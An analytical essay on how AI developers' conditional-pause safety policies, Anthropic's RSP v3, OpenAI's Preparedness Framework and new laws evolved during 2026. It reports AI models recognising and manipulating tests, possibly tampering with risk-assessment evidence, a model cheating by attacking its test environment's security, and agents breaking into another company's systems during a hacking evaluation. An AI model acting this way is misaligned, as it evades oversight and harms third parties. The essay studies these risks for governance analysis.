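The same ambiguity appeared in AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

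Models' growing ability to recognise tests further weakens the evidence. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declined to guarantee that it could always make a strong case against sabotage, because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It added that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and assessors would then have to consider whether those systems had tampered with the evidence.

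Hubinger's answer was the understanding-based evaluation, but Anthropic has not made one a condition of continuing. It plans to use interpretability when assessing how models behave and to publish noteworthy findings, but it does not specify how well developers must understand a model. Something similar to the "affirmative case" in its 2023 sketch of ASL-4 is now among its recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

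### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, called it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause and divided the old policy into what it would do regardless of other companies and what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore rewrote the policy before the condition for its escape clause was met, rather than invoking the clause.

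In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments", but the company publicly grades its own progress on them. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by pointing to the risks other developers' systems already pose, which comes close to the excuse it ruled out in 2023. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

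An appendix sets out when Anthropic still promises to delay. These promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
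| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until Anthropic matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic promises to wait if it is well ahead or if all its competitors are careful. It makes no promise for a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation most people worried about AI expect. It also doesn't promise to delay a model that could help experts design new biological weapons but could not yet automate research.

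The revisions that followed were modest. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. It also clarified that its research threshold meant a doubling in the rate of AI progress, a higher bar than a doubling of researchers' productivity. In version 3.2, later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, in May, it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

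Anthropic restricted the release of one model, Claude Mythos, that same spring. Its published notes on the policy do not connect the restriction to the policy, and nothing in the policy required a restricted release outside the situations in the appendix. The restriction was probably discretionary, so it is some evidence that the company will hold back a model when it sees reason to, but not that a written policy can make it do so.

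### The argument over version 3

Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025 and led the work on it. He said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. He had wanted RSPs to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. None of these goals needed an unbreakable promise. He took some of the blame for the change and said Anthropic was responsible for having given the impression that it had made such a promise.

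Karnofsky's practical argument concerned ASL-4, the level at which people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought pausing alone would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

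To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that describes RAND's highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". But in its new recommendations to the industry, Anthropic asks for security roughly at SL4, one level lower, even for models that could automate AI research. The quotation therefore makes the requirement sound harder to meet than Anthropic's own standard implies, though SL4 may still be out of reach for a company moving at Anthropic's speed.

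Karnofsky argued that the threat of a pause distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, at great cost and, he thought, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he expected it to be easier to write honestly about risk if doing so did not trigger a shutdown.

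I find this plausible as a description of the incentives, but it supports another remedy equally well.

In 2023, the commenter aaguirre proposed that an outside body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has moved some way towards this, but requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Karnofsky said suitable reviewers were hard to find, and that the threshold for requiring them should ideally be somewhat lower.

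Habryka called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". He did not accuse Karnofsky, whom he had found consistent over the years, but said other Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. Anthropic itself had told the British government that it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally". Karnofsky may well be right about what he wanted from RSPs, but Anthropic promised more than that.

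When Habryka brought up their 2023 exchange, Hubinger replied that he had been defending the clarity of the text and had never claimed it could not change. He also thought people should now put less weight on RSPs, since the regulation they depended on had become very unlikely. Habryka compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, changes its privacy policy and then shares them. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic had always published its procedure for amendments. But the critic in 2023 had asked when Anthropic would "actually pause", and readers cannot learn that from a text the company can rewrite, however clear it is.

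Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which treats the change as a matter of trust, quotes Habryka as saying that the old RSP was "obviously unworkable" and that abandoning it was right, but that people who break promises should be held accountable. Another commenter objected to the idea that a commitment can be dropped because keeping it would do no good. A threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack only if the other side believes it, even though retaliating after the attack would be pointless. On this view, a credible promise to pause might have restrained the race. Karnofsky doubted this because he thought some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. Anthropic's record can't settle the question, since the promise was never credible enough to test.

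### Which predictions held

Habryka's checklist prediction held at ASL-3, where Anthropic narrowed the measures, completed them, and launched its model. The sceptics were also right about the higher levels. Well before version 3, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called the company's presentation of its policy misleading, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the reviewer did not expect one. Habryka says he repeatedly told people that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. Under the rule he set for the prediction market, the version 3 rewrite points to "No", unless the security commitments had already caused a month's delay.

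Hubinger was right that public commitments would push a company to build safeguards it might otherwise have neglected. He was also right that the definition of ASL-4 would matter most, and that conditions at that level could force a real pause. Anthropic's leaders came to believe this too, and removed the commitment before it could take effect. Hubinger had expected companies to give up future value more easily than present value. In 2023 Anthropic did agree to a costly pause that still seemed distant, but by 2026 its leaders thought the pause might be less than two years away.

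## Whether the promises spread and became law

Hubinger's plan depended on most other developers adopting policies like Anthropic's and on governments imposing them on the rest. By early 2026 other developers had largely adopted such policies, at least on paper, but Hubinger wrote during the argument over version 3 that government mandates were now "extremely unlikely to happen".

### Twelve policies

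OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, two months after Hubinger's post. Google DeepMind became the third company to publish such a policy in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of its current policy. That month, as Open Philanthropy notes, 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. This commitment is a conditional pause, though each company chose its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies.

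If only the leading Western companies are counted, twelve policies may be close to the 80% that Hubinger had in mind, but METR's list includes no Chinese developer. The policies also differ in what they commit companies to do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force in the summer of 2026, has two thresholds for each type of danger. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI will not release such a model without adequate safeguards. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, meaning it creates a new kind of threat, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model crosses the Critical threshold for AI that improves AI if, for several months, it helps produce each new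 generation of models in a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024.

| | Promise to halt training | Escape clause | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 | Only for "highly capable" models, and only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors are careful | None needed, since Anthropic promises no delay when a careless competitor is close | Anthropic; its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risks others pose |
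| OpenAI, version 2 | Yes, at the Critical level; at the High level it only withholds release | It may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them, but must say so, must not meaningfully raise overall risk, and must stay more protective than the competitor | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |

OpenAI's promise is now the stronger of the two. Its weak point is the word "specified", because OpenAI can end a halt by writing a standard and deciding that the standard has been met. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI never says how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is close to Campos's complaint about Anthropic's use of "unlikely".

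Google has been more guarded. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it wrote only that it might put further development on hold if it lacked adequate safeguards. It published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The review of that version found that the new governance section was thin and that the whole policy still relied on the company's own judgement.

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken theirs. Google's April revision instead strengthened security, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals for models with dangerous potential for misuse. In August, OpenAI reached a threshold at which its own policy called for it to halt.

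### OpenAI reaches its threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

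OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only activities that did not yet meet its new security controls, though someone reading the framework strictly might have expected all work on Astra to stop.

By then OpenAI had another reason to slow down. A group of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from each other, and to extend automated monitoring to more of its training. It estimated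 that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer will slow down because of its own policy. OpenAI made real sacrifices and delayed its leading model, though no law required it to. But the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so an accident may have contributed as much as the threshold did. OpenAI also wrote the conditions for resuming while parts of its work were already on hold. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became this dangerous, but on 18 August it was still promising that update.

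The evidence for resuming was also mostly the kind that Hubinger distrusted. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That result is encouraging if Astra behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, but a model that recognised it was being tested would get the same score. OpenAI also planned to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions after release and stop anything that looked unauthorised.

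### What the laws require

Williams and Freund describe company policies like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. For the EU, this applies mainly to the code of practice that spells out the Act's duties for the most powerful models, since much of the Act predates the policies. Lawmakers took some parts of an RSP and left others out.

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. They must also report serious safety incidents and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state can fine them for breaking their own framework. The law sets no minimum level of safety for a model and no conditions under which a developer must stop. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its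 reasons within 30 days.

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law would have made little difference even if the commitment had been in Anthropic's legally required framework, because the company announced the change and explained it at length.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have placed a legal condition on deployment, though not on training. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers in New York will also have to publish a framework and follow it, but the Act sets no standard of safety that the framework must meet.

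The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Most leading Western developers have signed the Act's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply. Signatories set in advance the level of risk they will accept, and may keep developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

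This is the closest any of these laws comes to Hubinger's second step. A company would have to hold back a model whose risks it found unacceptable, and a regulator could challenge the company's reasoning. But each company proposes its own limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, includes risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code gives no figure for acceptable risk and does not require anything like an understanding-based evaluation.

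| | Publish a policy | Follow it | Meet a set safety standard | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Signatories send it to the regulator and may have to publish a summary | Yes, for signatories | A duty to reduce systemic risks, with no fixed level | Signatories must hold back a model whose risks they judge unacceptable; the Commission can order withdrawal |

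Companies have also begun to separate their compliance documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework on 28 May to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If a promise to halt appears only in the voluntary document, a law that enforces the compliance document may not bind the company to that promise.

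Karnofsky had concluded that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". That is fair for the United States, but it gives the European code slightly too little credit. Williams and Freund accepted much of Anthropic's case for version 3, but concluded from it that if only regulation can stop careless companies from setting the pace, Anthropic should campaign for stronger rules much harder than it had.

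Habryka thought the record counted against the whole strategy. He argued that politicians had shown less interest in conditional rules than in direct ones, such as limits on the computing power used for training, which need no elaborate system of tests. A defender of RSPs replied that he had seen almost no interest in limiting training runs, as opposed to making companies report large ones, and that the record was even worse for advocates of an immediate pause. The laws passed so far support the defender, because they adopt reporting and planning duties from RSPs and none of them caps computing power.

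### A halt with no published conditions

The US government soon showed that it could stop a company without any such law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

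Hubinger expected governments to find it hard to make companies give up value they already had, but in this case a government took two working products off the market for nearly three weeks.

In most other respects, it was a poor match for a conditional pause. Hubinger wanted the conditions published in advance, which would let developers prepare safeguards early and outsiders check whether the rules were strict enough. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. The order also applied to the use of finished models, so it did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones.

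The episode weakens the claim that regulation with real force is politically impossible, but gives little support to the idea that such regulation would grow out of company policies. Congress may still act. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026), but a bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

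### From pausing to pacing

By autumn the heads of the leading companies were asking for something like a slowdown. In June, Amodei had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were not enough. In September, he called for developers to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents.

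Amodei still thought that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Supporters of a conditional pause had made the same argument that year. Amodei now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he added that pacing did not mean halting training.

His plan began with outside evaluators, such as METR, who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with government help where competition law might get in the way, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

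Embedded evaluators would supply some of the outside checking that both Hubinger and his critics wanted in 2023. But as Amodei described the role, they would verify and report, with no power to stop a company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked why the industry should police itself at all and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it now proposed to slow.

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation and some voluntary steps. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

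Anthropic is now delaying training, nine months after it withdrew its promise to do so. A fixed waiting period is more like the six-month pause of the 2023 letter than an RSP, because it ends on a set date whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. It is useful if evaluators can find serious problems in that time and the company waits longer when they do.

### Limits based on prediction

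OpenAI's proposal is closer to Hubinger's. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits on capability (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked laboratories to agree on such limits and to require adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

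Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word in a passage. If the pieces that actually came next were given probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the model's loss is the average of −ln *p* over all *n* pieces, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options each time. A better model that gave each correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

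A limit on capability would therefore be a lower bound on perplexity. Developers could train models down to the first bound, but would have to reach the first safety milestone before going below it. To compare models fairly, they would have to measure perplexity on the same text and in the same units.

A limit on perplexity would avoid one of the main objections to RSPs, because it would apply even if no tester had thought of the dangers a better model might bring. The limits on computing power that many pause advocates preferred share this advantage. But nobody can say which dangers appear at a given perplexity, so the limit lacks the clear link to risk that Hubinger thought would persuade sceptics.

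Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers could easily game it. And a limit on pretraining would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

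The last problem is serious because developers who stopped at the agreed perplexity could move their computing power to reinforcement learning and keep making their models more capable without crossing the limit. They would also rely more on a kind of training that can teach models to cheat for rewards. Pachocki had allowed for other measurements alongside loss, and a workable limit would probably need them. Developers would then have to choose capability tests again, with the familiar worry that companies would train against them.

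Even so, Pachocki's plan is the fullest revival of the conditional pause since Anthropic dropped its commitment. It has a trigger for pausing and a condition for resuming. The condition includes understanding how models behave, which Hubinger had considered essential, but no one has settled what developers must understand or how they would prove it. The plan is also voluntary, and unless every leading developer joins, those that do will have the same reason to abandon it that Anthropic gave in February.

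On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could eventually help governments enforce a shared limit, but the proposal does not yet name a capability at which a developer would have to stop. Burnham has also indicated that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes an AI law.
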